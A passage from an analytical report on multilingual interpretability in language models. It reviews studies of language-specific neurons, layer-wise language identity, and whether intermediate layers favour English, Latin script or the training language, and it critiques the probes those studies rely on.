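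The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, which Harrasse and colleagues take as a sign that English is the default output and needs less explicit marking. This agrees with the graphs for Haiku.

They also report that between 77 and 84 percent of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English. By their definition, a feature is specific to a language if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those texts were in each, so such a large overlap should be impossible.

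### Why does a shared circuit work less well in Arabic?

A model can share features across languages in its middle layers and still do worse in some of them. Harrasse and colleagues studied failures on the prompt *The opposite of "men" is "*. In the model trained on 90 percent English text, the graph for Arabic lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. The model tended to copy the Arabic word for "men" instead of giving its opposite. The missing group did appear in the models trained on 50 percent English or less. When the researchers added it to the 90 percent model and suppressed the copying features, the model gave the right answer.

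They trace part of the problem to tokenization. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, but it used 1.97 tokens per word for Arabic and 1.53 for English, and the pieces of Arabic words rarely matched meaningful units. The first few layers had to put these words back together. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connections from its tokens to the features for the answer (correlation of −0.82).

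They also trained the models further on Arabic, German or Chinese and compared the features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features for the target language became stronger. Early layers became better at assembling words in Arabic and German, but not in Chinese.

In this account, the shared circuit exists but gets a weak signal from split words, and weak late features then turn its result into the wrong word or a less likely one. The intervention supports this account only modestly. The researchers tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction and kept those that worked best. Strongly promoting features for women while suppressing those for men would probably produce "women" even if the original failure had another cause. The correlation cannot separate the effect of tokenization from those of other differences between the languages, such as script and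 grammar. Extra training on Arabic would probably also strengthen the features that produce Arabic words, wherever the original weakness lay.

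## Is language-specific information confined to the early and late layers?

Language-specific information may not be confined to the early and late layers, although many summaries now describe the middle layers as free of language-specific processing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the sparse features that respond to only one language were mostly in the first and last layers, and early studies of individual neurons reported a similar pattern in open models such as Llama-2. But later work found that in newer models, the language-specific neurons are mostly in the second half of the network, with little sign of an early group. Researchers can also tell a sentence's language from the vectors at every layer of a small Llama model.

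### How to score a neuron

A neuron in these studies is usually one unit of a feed-forward layer. It takes a weighted sum of the vector at a token position, passes the result through a fixed function, and counts as active if the output is above zero. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through Llama-2 and recorded how often each neuron was active. If pₖ is the proportion of tokens in language k that activate a neuron, they first divide it by the total over all languages:

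qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

The neuron's score is the entropy of the results:

LAPE = −Σ qₖ · log qₖ

A neuron with a low language activation probability entropy (LAPE) score is active mostly in one or two languages. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest scores, excluding any that were rarely active in any language. In Llama-2-70B, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5 percent of the tokens in at least one language.

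Four invented neurons show how this works with three languages and natural logarithms:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Proportions after dividing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.74 |

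Neuron A responds mainly to French. Neuron B is equally active in all three languages and has the highest possible score. Neuron C responds to two related languages and scores lower than A, so a "language-specific" neuron can respond to more than one language. Neuron D is almost never active but has the same score as A, so the method needs the activity threshold.

The score depends on which languages the researchers include. Without Spanish in the set, neuron C would look specific to French alone. The cut-off also selects about 1 percent of the neurons in any model. The method can therefore show where the most selective neurons are, but not how much language-specific information each layer contains.

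### Where are these neurons in Llama-2?

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 such neurons among the 2.29 million in Llama-2-70B. English had 836 of them, while each of the other languages had about 5,000 to 6,200. They suggest that a dominant language needs fewer dedicated neurons. The scoring method could also lower the English count, because a neuron that handles English but is also active in other languages would get a high score and be excluded. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the same score to models that include Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, and also found fewer neurons for English than for Persian and Danish.

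Language-specific neurons are distributed very unevenly over the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. The second layer's figure appears to be the sum of the counts for the seven languages, 6,884. Neurons that respond to several languages count more than once in this sum, so the number of distinct neurons is lower.

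Grouping the same counts by relative depth gives a less tidy picture:

| Layers | Depth | Neurons, summed over languages | Proportion of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | early | about 9,100 | 26% |
| 20–59 | middle | about 9,500 | 28% |
| 60–80 | late | about 15,900 | 46% |

Three quarters of the language-specific neurons in the early layers are in the second layer, and the third layer has only 26. Most of those in the middle layers are in layers 48 to 59, where the counts are already rising. The counts are therefore lowest from about layer 5 to layer 47. In the smallest Llama-2, the early peak is in the first layer.

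To explain the pattern, Tang and colleagues compared the vectors of translated texts. The similarity between translations rose quickly over the first layers and then gradually declined, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. They infer that the early neurons bring different languages into a shared space and that the late ones turn the result into the vocabulary of a particular language. The two curves fit this account but do not show that the neurons cause the change in similarity.

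### What happens when researchers switch them off?

Tang and colleagues then set the activations of one language's neurons to zero. Perplexity, which rises when a model gives a lower probability to the words that actually follow in a text, rose mostly for that language. When they instead chose neurons that were active on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens, the effects showed no clear pattern by language.

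They also had Llama-2-70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Some of the results were:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Indonesian answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.42 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.56 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.59 |
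| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.34 |

Switching off random neurons made little difference, so the selected ones matter. But they are less language-specific than their name suggests. Switching off the Spanish neurons harmed the French answers almost as much as switching off the French ones. Chinese and Japanese also share about a quarter of their neurons, perhaps because the two languages share characters. In one example, the model answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English when its Simplified Chinese neurons were switched off.

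The opposite intervention can correct a model that answers in the wrong language. Llama-2-70B replied in Indonesian to only 40 percent of Indonesian questions, but to 99 percent when Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation for that language. These experiments show that the neurons affect the output language. They don't show what the early and late groups each contribute, because the researchers changed a language's neurons in all layers at once.

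### Is the early peak general?

Kojima and colleagues instead selected neurons by how well their average output over a text separated one language from five others, using 500 texts in each of the six languages. For each language, they kept the 1,000 neurons whose high values best indicated it and the 1,000 whose low values did. In XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2, both groups were mainly in the first and last few layers, and any two languages shared fewer than 5 percent of their selected neurons.

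Fixing these neurons at their typical values for a language could change which language a model wrote in without a prompt. The smallest XGLM model went from never writing in German to doing so 95 percent of the time. Llama-2-7B was harder to control: on average, it wrote in the chosen language 15 percent of the time before the intervention and 36 percent after it.

The two methods give different results for BLOOM. Kojima and colleagues found a group of language-specific neurons in the early layers of versions with up to 3 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter version, Tang and colleagues found none in the first four layers and very few in the first half, with numbers rising steeply towards the end. The difference could be due to the size of the model or the method. Kojima and colleagues also count many more units as neurons, 1.36 million in Llama-2-7B compared with Tang and colleagues'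 352,000.

Findings on newer models are closer to this second result. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the entropy score to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Aya-Expanse models, using 21 languages. In Llama-3.1, which has 32 layers, the language-specific neurons are mostly in layers 17 to 28, and their number peaks at layers 27 and 28. The first half has only small peaks, around layers 3–4 and 8–9. In the other models, these neurons are also concentrated in the deeper layers.

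So not all language models have an early peak in language-specific information. A concentration in the late layers appears in all of these studies, although in Llama-3.1 it begins about 53% of the way through the model, well inside the middle layers.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data explain the change. Tokenization could also explain it, because newer models tend to have larger vocabularies than Llama-2, so their first layers may have fewer word fragments to combine. That explanation would fit the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, which also has a large vocabulary, but not the early group that Kojima and colleagues found in smaller BLOOM models. The newer study also used web text instead of Wikipedia alone, covered three times as many languages, and did not include Llama-2. Running old and new models on the same texts would show how much of the difference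 comes from the models.

The late neurons do influence the output. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each language and tried to make it answer in another. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero and added the average activation to those for the target language. With the 5 percent of neurons that scored lowest, this worked in 55 percent of cases and worked better for languages that are common in training data.

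English was harder to remove. Setting the English neurons to zero did not move the model away from English. Setting them to −1 made some answers come out in Spanish, French or Russian, but others stayed in English. Switching off a language's neurons therefore does not necessarily remove all information about that language.

### Switching neurons off by layer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, tested groups of layers separately. They include units in the attention heads as well as in the feed-forward layers, and measure how much each one matters for a text c:

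importance(N, c) = | output of the layer without N − output of the layer with N |

The bars stand for the length of the difference between the two vectors. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance is above a threshold for every text in that language. Switching off these neurons, about 0.13 percent of the total, reduced Mistral-7B's average summarization score across four languages from 25.8 to 0.2. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the score at 25.7.

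They then divided the 32 layers of Mistral into three groups and switched off the neurons for one language at a time. The table shows how the scores changed, in points, for English and on average for the other languages:

| Task | Neurons switched off in | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | first 6 layers | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Reading comprehension | layers 7–29 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
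| Reading comprehension | last 3 layers | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | layers 7–29 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Mathematics | first 6 and last 3 layers | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Knowledge questions | attention, layers 7–29 | −10.1 | −8.6 |
| Knowledge questions | feed-forward, layers 7–29 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Summarization | last 3 layers | +0.3 | −1.5 |

Zhao and colleagues infer a version of the translation account from these results and from decoding the layers. In their version, the first layers turn the question into English, the middle layers use attention to reason in English and feed-forward networks to draw on multilingual knowledge, and the last layers produce an answer in the original language.

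The evidence for the first step is fairly good, since switching off neurons in the first six layers harms the other languages much more than English. However, the researchers set the boundary between the first two groups of layers where this effect was largest for Chinese reading comprehension, so the reading comprehension result is not fully independent of that choice.

The evidence for reasoning in English is weaker. Switching off another language's neurons in layers 7 to 29 harms performance in English, which could happen because every language relies on English there or because the languages share these neurons. The selection method only requires a neuron to matter in one language, so it can pick up shared neurons. In the mathematics test, switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered the English score by 6.8 points, nearly as much as switching off the selected ones.

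Zhao and colleagues checked for shared neurons by repeating the mathematics test without those that also counted as English. Scores in the other languages then fell by 6.1 points instead of 8.0, so most of the effect remained. However, they left the attention neurons in layers 7 to 29 switched on in this test, and switching those off had lowered English scores the most on knowledge questions.

Another result suggests that the neurons are not exclusive to one language. When the researchers trained only the selected neurons on Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, using 400 documents per language, the average English score rose from 41.1 to 44.6. Zhao and colleagues see this as a benefit of a clear division between languages, but training neurons that served only Thai would be unlikely to improve English.

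The study also found that in Mistral, the number of selected neurons in the attention heads fell in the middle layers, while the number in the feed-forward layers stayed about the same throughout. Tang and colleagues counted only feed-forward neurons and found far fewer in the middle layers of Llama-2. The models differ, but part of the drop in Llama-2 may come from how the entropy score selects neurons.

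### Language identity at every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 16 layers. At every layer, they averaged the token vectors in each sentence. They then averaged the resulting sentence vectors for each language to get its centroid and checked which centroid was nearest to each sentence.

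At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98 and 99.9 percent of the sentences in each of the three languages were nearest to their own language's centroid. If a layer held no information about language, the figure would be about a third. The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5 percent, for Spanish at layer 2. With sentences from TED talks, the lowest was 92.1 percent, for French at layer 3. Both are early layers, where the usual account would predict a clear separation between languages.

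They also trained a classifier on averaged vectors from about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. The table shows its F1 score, averaged over all the languages. F1 combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier identifies with how often its labels are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Layer | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0.88 |
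| 9, 10 | 0.89 |
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.88 |

The classifier's score hardly changes with depth and is as high in the middle layers as in the last one. For Spanish, it rises from 0.93 at layer 1 to 0.97 in layers 6 to 13. Script probably explains some of the differences between languages. Thai, the only language in the data that uses the Thai script, scores 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Hindi stays between 0.74 and 0.77 because the classifier confuses it with other languages written in Devanagari.

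Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the main factor organizing the vectors at every layer. They suggest that all layers contain language-specific information but express it to different degrees, though they do not rule out shared concepts in the middle layers.

### Can both results be true?

The centroid test only compares languages with one another, so it does not show that language matters more than content. Suppose a sentence vector has 100 entries for content, each +1 or −1 depending on what the sentence says. It also has one entry for language, which is +1 for Portuguese and −1 for Spanish. Over many sentences on different subjects, the content entries average out to about 0. The two centroids then differ only in the language entry, and every sentence is nearest to its own language's centroid.

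Yet the language entry makes up only 1 part in 101 of each vector's squared length. A Portuguese sentence and its Spanish translation have a cosine of (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, while two unrelated Portuguese sentences have a cosine of about 0.01. The same vectors would therefore score perfectly for language in the centroid test and still be very similar across translations. Wu and colleagues measured the similarity of translations when they tested the semantic hub hypothesis.

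Neuron counts can be compatible with this. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a language signal from an early layer remains unless a later layer cancels it. The middle layers can pass it on without any specialised neurons, and neurons in the late layers can then respond to it. In the toy model at the start of this report, the third entry, which marked the prompt as Chinese, worked this way.

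If language and content occupy different directions, a model can therefore have shared concepts and few specialised neurons while language identity remains recoverable. The averaging experiments by Dumas and colleagues support this separation for single nouns. But the explanation remains an inference, because no study here measured neuron counts and centroid distances in the same model, or tested directly whether the language signal that Martins and Dunn found is separate from the content.

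Averaging vectors over a sentence makes its language easy to detect because every token contributes to the average. A few words, such as the Portuguese "não", could reveal the language even if the vectors at most other positions were language-neutral. The average also reveals little about the last-token position. In Llama-2-7B, patching that position before layer 12 did not change the output language, although the earlier words in the prompt were in particular languages.

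The centroids also depend on the kind of text. Martins and Dunn tested short sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"), both alone and after a sentence that was clearly Portuguese or Spanish. At layer 15, every example was nearest to the French centroid, with or without the preceding sentence. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches, so in the last layers, distance from them probably reflects style or length as well as language.

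All of these measurements come from one model with a billion parameters. Larger models may share more between languages, as the comparison between Haiku and a smaller model suggested. *CLaS-Bench* also found that a classifier could identify the language from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so this is not limited to the smallest models. It is unknown whether the centroids would be equally distinct in a larger model.

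Finally, a classifier can detect information that the model does not use. The score of 0.91 at layer 1 suggests that much of the information comes directly from the input words, and later layers may leave it in place. The patching experiments show that later layers use some of the language information in middle-layer vectors, but they do not show that later layers use the information the classifier detects. To test whether the model uses the signal that Martins and Dunn found, researchers would have to remove the difference between two centroids at a middle layer and check whether the model still understood the input and answered in the right language.

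## Why do the middle layers look English?

In Llama-2, the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers even when both the prompt and the answer are in other languages. This may be because the model's training data contains far more English than anything else. The Latin alphabet may also matter, because English shares it with many other languages common in training text. Alternatively, the English may come largely from the lens itself.

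These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the training data is the cause, a model trained on a lot of Japanese should show Japanese words. If the alphabet is the cause, the lens should show Latin letters that don't necessarily spell English words. If the lens is the cause, another probe should find less English in the same vectors.

### Does the latent language follow the training data?

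Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models that each have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The table gives their training text, the latent language one would expect if the most common training languages determine it, and what the logit lens showed when the answer was in Japanese:

| Model | Training text | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
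| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, trained further on 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | English and Japanese | mostly Japanese |

In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared from the intermediate layers when the model repeated Japanese words or named things from Japanese descriptions. The language of the task must matter too, because an even split of the training data doesn't explain this by itself.

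Recent training seems to influence a model more than its share of the total training text would suggest. Swallow's developers started with Llama-2, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 billion. By these figures, only about 4 percent of Swallow's total training text was Japanese and about 86 percent was English, yet Japanese words had a noticeable probability in its intermediate layers.

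A Japanese answer to a Japanese prompt is a weak test, because the lens may only show that the model reached its answer early. French and Chinese prompts are more informative because neither the input nor the output is Japanese. In LLM-jp's intermediate layers, Japanese words were considerably more probable than English ones when the model had to answer in Chinese, but English words were more probable when it had to answer in French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two main training languages favours the one closer to the target language.

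Swallow was less consistent. English usually ranked above Japanese, but Japanese was more probable in translation from Chinese to French than from French to Chinese. The researchers suggest that Swallow's training text may have contained French-Chinese word pairs, but they could not check this.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, covers eight specialised models. Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic each have one English-centred model with further training in that language and one model trained on a mixture of languages from the start. When the models named things from descriptions in the language they specialised in, the intermediate layers still decoded mainly to English in most of the first group, but mainly to the specialised language in the second. The second group includes Jais, an Arabic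 model whose training text had twice as much English as Arabic, so a language doesn't need to be the most common one in the training text to appear in the intermediate layers.

The only exception in the second group was the French model, Lucie, which sometimes gave English words a higher probability. Zhong and colleagues think this is because some of the English words in their dataset also exist in French.

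In one example, the later LLM-jp model has to translate the French "préparation" into Chinese (准备). In the intermediate layers, the lens shows the Japanese word, 準備, just as it showed the English "flower" in Llama-2. This shows that the language in the intermediate layers need not be English.

### How much depends on the tokenizer?

Many of the words in these experiments take several tokens. Zhong and colleagues therefore multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens at each layer:

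P(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

p₁ is the probability that the lens assigns to the first token, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the second after the researchers supply the first, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities tends to lower the figure for words with many tokens. Llama-2 encodes many Japanese characters as bytes, usually three per character, so a two-character word can take six tokens. If the lens assigns each token 80 percent, the whole word gets 26 percent, while a single-token English word would get 80 percent.

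Swallow has a vocabulary of 43,176 tokens and the first LLM-jp model has 96,867, compared with 32,000 for Llama-2. Japanese words probably take fewer tokens in both models than in Llama-2, which would raise the measured probability of those words even if the middle layers were the same. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the training text from that of the tokenizer.

Chinese and Japanese also overlap. The researchers chose words that differ between the two languages, but some pairs share a character, such as 音乐 and 音楽 ("music"). If the tokenizer splits these words, the shared first character counts towards both languages, which could make Japanese look more probable when the answer is Chinese.

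### Balanced models and reasoning models

The training-data explanation fits Aya-23 less well. Its developers describe its training mixture as balanced across 23 languages, so English should have little advantage. Trinley and colleagues ran the logit lens on the 8-billion-parameter version over 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. More languages appeared in its intermediate layers than in those of Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 13. English was still the most probable language in Aya-23's intermediate layers.

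The training corpus is not public, so outsiders cannot check how balanced it was. One of the main examples also translates from English, which makes the model more likely to favour English words. In that example, Japanese tokens appear in layers 20 to 27 before the model answers in Chinese. The researchers think Aya draws on related languages, although they acknowledge that some tokens may belong to both Japanese and Chinese.

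Across all three models studied, the output language influenced the intermediate layers more than the input language did. The output language significantly changed the readings for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the input language. Part of what the lens shows may therefore be an early version of the answer, rather than a language the model always works in.

Further training in a language can also have a larger effect than it did in most of Zhong and colleagues' models. Trinley and colleagues tested Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 with extra Chinese training and about 20,000 more vocabulary tokens. Chinese was the most probable language in most of its layers, even when the source text was English.

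*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Jinnai started with a newer model called Swallow, which its developers built by training Qwen-3-8B further on Japanese, and rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark, even when the instructions were in English. When Jinnai skipped the Japanese pretraining and applied the first stages of the same procedure directly to Qwen-3, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps.

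If pretraining text sets the latent language, CAT-Thinking and Swallow should have similar middle layers, and Qwen-3 should differ from both. Jinnai tested this with the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning, using mathematics, science and coding questions. Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking were similar until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages.

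This fits the prediction and suggests that the reward mainly affected the choice of output language in the layers near the end. Jinnai sees a deeper change, because CAT-Thinking's top tokens appeared to be mostly Japanese from the early layers, while Swallow's included many Chinese tokens. But that observation comes from inspecting the tokens by hand. The curves only separate English from everything else, since Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to tell apart token by token.

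Written reasoning depends on training data in a similar way. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that two Qwen models solve mathematics problems at least as well when they reason in Chinese as in English, and that an LLM-jp model does best in Japanese. These results concern the models' written output and don't show which language their hidden layers favour.

Other work on reasoning models gives English a larger role. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that internal predictions develop in much the same way across languages and broadly match the pattern for English. They take this as a sign of an English-centred path, but the patterns would also match if all languages shared a path that was not centred on English.

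### English or the Latin alphabet?

Most English tokens consist of Latin letters, so a preference for English is easy to confuse with a preference for Latin script. Romanized words from other languages help separate the two because they use Latin letters but aren't English. For example, "kaduva" is the romanized Malayalam word for "tiger".

*RomanLens* (2025) introduced the term "latent romanization" for romanized forms that appear in the intermediate layers before a model writes in a non-Latin script. *The Latin Substrate* looked for them in transliteration, which changes the script of a word but keeps its sound. When Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the lens shows the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appear.

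The researchers then tested more than 130 words on five models. In the last ten layers of each model, they measured the share of generation steps at which a romanized piece of the word had a probability above 0.1. Romanized forms appeared for all five target scripts tried with Malayalam, and more often than *RomanLens* had found in translation. This may be because transliteration depends on sound, so an English translation such as "tiger" would not help. The result shows that latent words can be in Latin script without being English, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that depend on meaning.

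Interventions show a similar preference for Latin script. The researchers took 900 sentences, each in both its usual script and Latin letters, and subtracted one script's average vector from the other's. When they added this difference at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model switched scripts and largely preserved the meaning. In one example, it answered a Hindi question in romanized Hindi instead of Devanagari. If the vector had pushed the model towards English, the answer should have been in English.

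A combined vector built from Hindi and Arabic usually shifted languages written in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts towards Latin script. In the opposite direction, the results were much less uniform. Polish sometimes drifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script, and French towards Arabic script. The vector therefore seems to represent a broad difference between Latin and non-Latin writing.

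Individual attention heads show the same asymmetry. Patching five heads in layers 20 to 30 of 32 at every generated token turned romanized Hindi output into Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. Patching them only at the first token worked for 36 percent. For the switch from Devanagari to Latin letters, patching at every token worked for 77 percent and patching only at the first token worked for 4 percent.

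Switching off the top ten heads made 20 percent of Devanagari outputs change to Latin script, while romanized outputs never changed to Devanagari. The researchers conclude that Latin script is the default. But 80 percent of the Devanagari outputs did not change, so the model has other ways to choose a script. The test also measures changes in script, not language, so it doesn't show whether English is part of the default.

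The alphabet cannot explain all of the English in the intermediate layers. When Llama-2 translates from French to German, the intermediate words are English even though the input and output also use Latin letters. LLM-jp's intermediate layers can also favour Japanese characters before the model gives a Chinese answer. A preference for Latin script may itself come from the training data, since most of the Latin-script text used to train many models is English.

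### Three probes on the same vectors

All the decoding results so far rely on the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues asked whether other probes would produce the same results from the same vectors. They used 12 models, from GPT-2 to recent multilingual ones, and up to 27 languages.

They first repeated the usual word-translation task in Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. When English was neither the source nor the target language, English words remained fairly probable in Llama-2, less so in Aya, and least in Apertus, whose training data is the most multilingual. This result supports the training-data explanation, but it again depends on the logit lens.

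For a broader test, they used 882 exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. They examined vectors from the middle of each question instead of the last token, and compared three ways of identifying a language.

One is the usual logit lens, here called the *raw logit lens*. To measure language in ordinary text, the researchers used the lens to generate short continuations from an intermediate layer and passed them to a program that identifies languages. They did the same with the *tuned lens*, which corrects the vector before decoding it:

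p = softmax(U · norm(Aⱼh + bⱼ))

The matrix Aⱼ and the offset bⱼ make up the correction for layer j. The researchers trained them on web text, with equal numbers of examples from 27 languages.

The third probe, a *Gaussian mixture*, is the group's geometric method and does not use U. For each language, the researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to vectors from up to 100 prompts. At each layer, the probability that a new vector h belongs to language ℓ is

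q(ℓ) = N(h; μ_ℓ, Σ_ℓ) / Σₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

N(h; μ, Σ) is the height at h of the distribution with centre μ and spread Σ. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate languages.

In the second half of the layers, the three probes gave different pictures:

| Probe | What it uses | Languages it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Words decoded from the unchanged vector | More English, especially in less multilingual models |
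| Tuned lens | Words decoded after a trained correction | The language of the question |
| Gaussian mixture | Position among vectors from known languages | The language of the question, with less English |

The difference between the raw lens and the mixture was especially clear in Llama-3.1. At relative depths of 0.50 to 0.75, the lens still showed a lot of English, but the mixture already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both gave English little probability.

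How much English the raw lens shows depends partly on what counts as English. In the word tasks, an English token counts only if it can begin the correct translation, while in free continuations any English text counts. The raw lens showed far more English in free continuations, so percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable.

The mixture still assigned some vectors to English in Llama-2 and Aya-23. In Llama-2, it also assigned some to languages that were not in the question. In Aya-23, assignments to English rose and then fell across the layers. In Apertus, almost all the wrong assignments were to languages other than English. Decoding through U therefore doesn't fully explain the English in Llama-2 and Aya-23.

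### Do the probes agree more after training?

Bayazit and colleagues checked how often the raw lens and the mixture named the same top language in OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, at ten points from about 210 billion to almost 4 trillion training tokens. Agreement stayed low in both models throughout. If the probes were noisy measurements of the same thing, they might have agreed more as training made the models' language signals clearer.

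In OLMo-2, the mixture separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint. The lens's predictions became more confident over roughly the first 20 to 30 percent of training, and confident predictions of a language other than the prompt's slowly became more common. In Apertus, both probes changed sharply between 20 and 40 percent of training, after which the top language had a probability of around 0.9 in the late layers. Agreement between the probes was especially low in this model, so their predictions can differ even when they are confident.

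Base and instruction-tuned versions differed only slightly. The researchers had expected instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, to make the intermediate layers more English because much of the data for it is in English. The subject of the questions also made little difference, but the results varied a good deal between models and between probes.

### Why might the other probes miss English?

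A probe that gives a lower figure for English is not necessarily more accurate. Wendler and colleagues warned that the tuned lens may show the final answer before the model has reached it.

This can happen in the toy model from the start of this report, where the middle vector (1, 0, 5) decodes to "flower" and a later layer turns it into (1, 4, 5), which decodes to 花. A tuned lens could learn the same step from examples, by adding 0.8 times the third entry to the second. It would then decode the middle layer as 花 with 95 percent probability. The English would disappear from the reading, even though the model's middle vector would still be (1, 0, 5).

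In a real model, the correction can only approximate what the later layers do. The raw lens also makes errors, and Bayazit and colleagues note that its output was hard to interpret in some models. A trained correction can fix the mismatch between middle and final vectors, but it can also hide a real English stage, and we can't tell from the decoded words which has happened.

The mixture has a different weakness. Its training vectors are labeled by *input* language, whatever the model has done with them by that layer. Suppose a model translated every Chinese prompt into English by layer 16 but kept a small marker for Chinese. The mixture would learn to label vectors with this marker as Chinese, including those from new Chinese prompts.

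Suppose English prompts in the toy model give vectors near (1, 0, 0) and Chinese prompts give vectors near (1, 0, 5), with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry. The odds that a vector of exactly (1, 0, 5) is Chinese are then e^(25/2), or about 270,000 to 1. The first entry, which makes the lens show "flower", is near 1 for both languages, so it does not affect these odds. The mixture can therefore assign a vector to Chinese with near certainty even when the lens's most probable word is English.

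The mixture would detect an English stage only if Chinese prompts moved close to the region that English prompts occupy. Even then, the region might represent a shared kind of processing rather than English words. Martins and Dunn could recover the input language from every layer of a small Llama model, so some trace of that language may well survive even when the content becomes more English.

After reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions, the researchers also treated these dimensions as independent within each language. If 200 dimensions each favoured one language by a factor of only 1.05, the combined odds would be about 17,000 to 1. Where the dimensions are correlated, multiplying the odds counts the same evidence more than once and makes the mixture's probabilities too extreme. The researchers had also fitted the mixture to ordinary sentences, so for the exam questions it had to classify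 vectors from a different kind of text.

### What does the lens leave unexplained?

Comparing logit lens results across models cannot fully separate the effect of training data from that of the probe, because each model learns its own unembedding from the same text as its middle layers. Japanese training text could make LLM-jp's middle layers more Japanese, or make its unembedding rank Japanese tokens higher. Either would produce the pattern that Zhong and colleagues found.

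In one example from the 2024 study, they asked Llama-2, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. The correct answer is April, the fourth month, but the intermediate layers favoured "September" and "nine", which is when American schools start. If the lens merely preferred English words, it should have shown "April" or "four". This suggests that English text also influences the content of the intermediate predictions.

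This is only one question, though, and the model may have learned a general association between schools and September. The later version of the study used 49 questions about "our country" and found that Llama-2 favoured American answers in most intermediate layers. But the American reference answers were in English and the Japanese ones in Japanese, so those averages do not distinguish a preference for American content from a preference for English.

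Interventions offer better evidence because researchers judge them by the model's output, not by decoding an intermediate layer. English steering vectors generally worked best in the experiments by Schut and colleagues, and Qian and Scherrer could switch Gemma's output to English at an earlier layer than to most other languages. The probe explanation does not predict either result. A bias in the logit lens cannot make an English steering vector more effective, because the lens does not affect the model's output.

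However, these interventions do not show that the middle layers mainly contain English words. The English steering vectors may be cleaner, and an early switch to English may concern only the output. The raw lens could still exaggerate how much English the middle layers contain.

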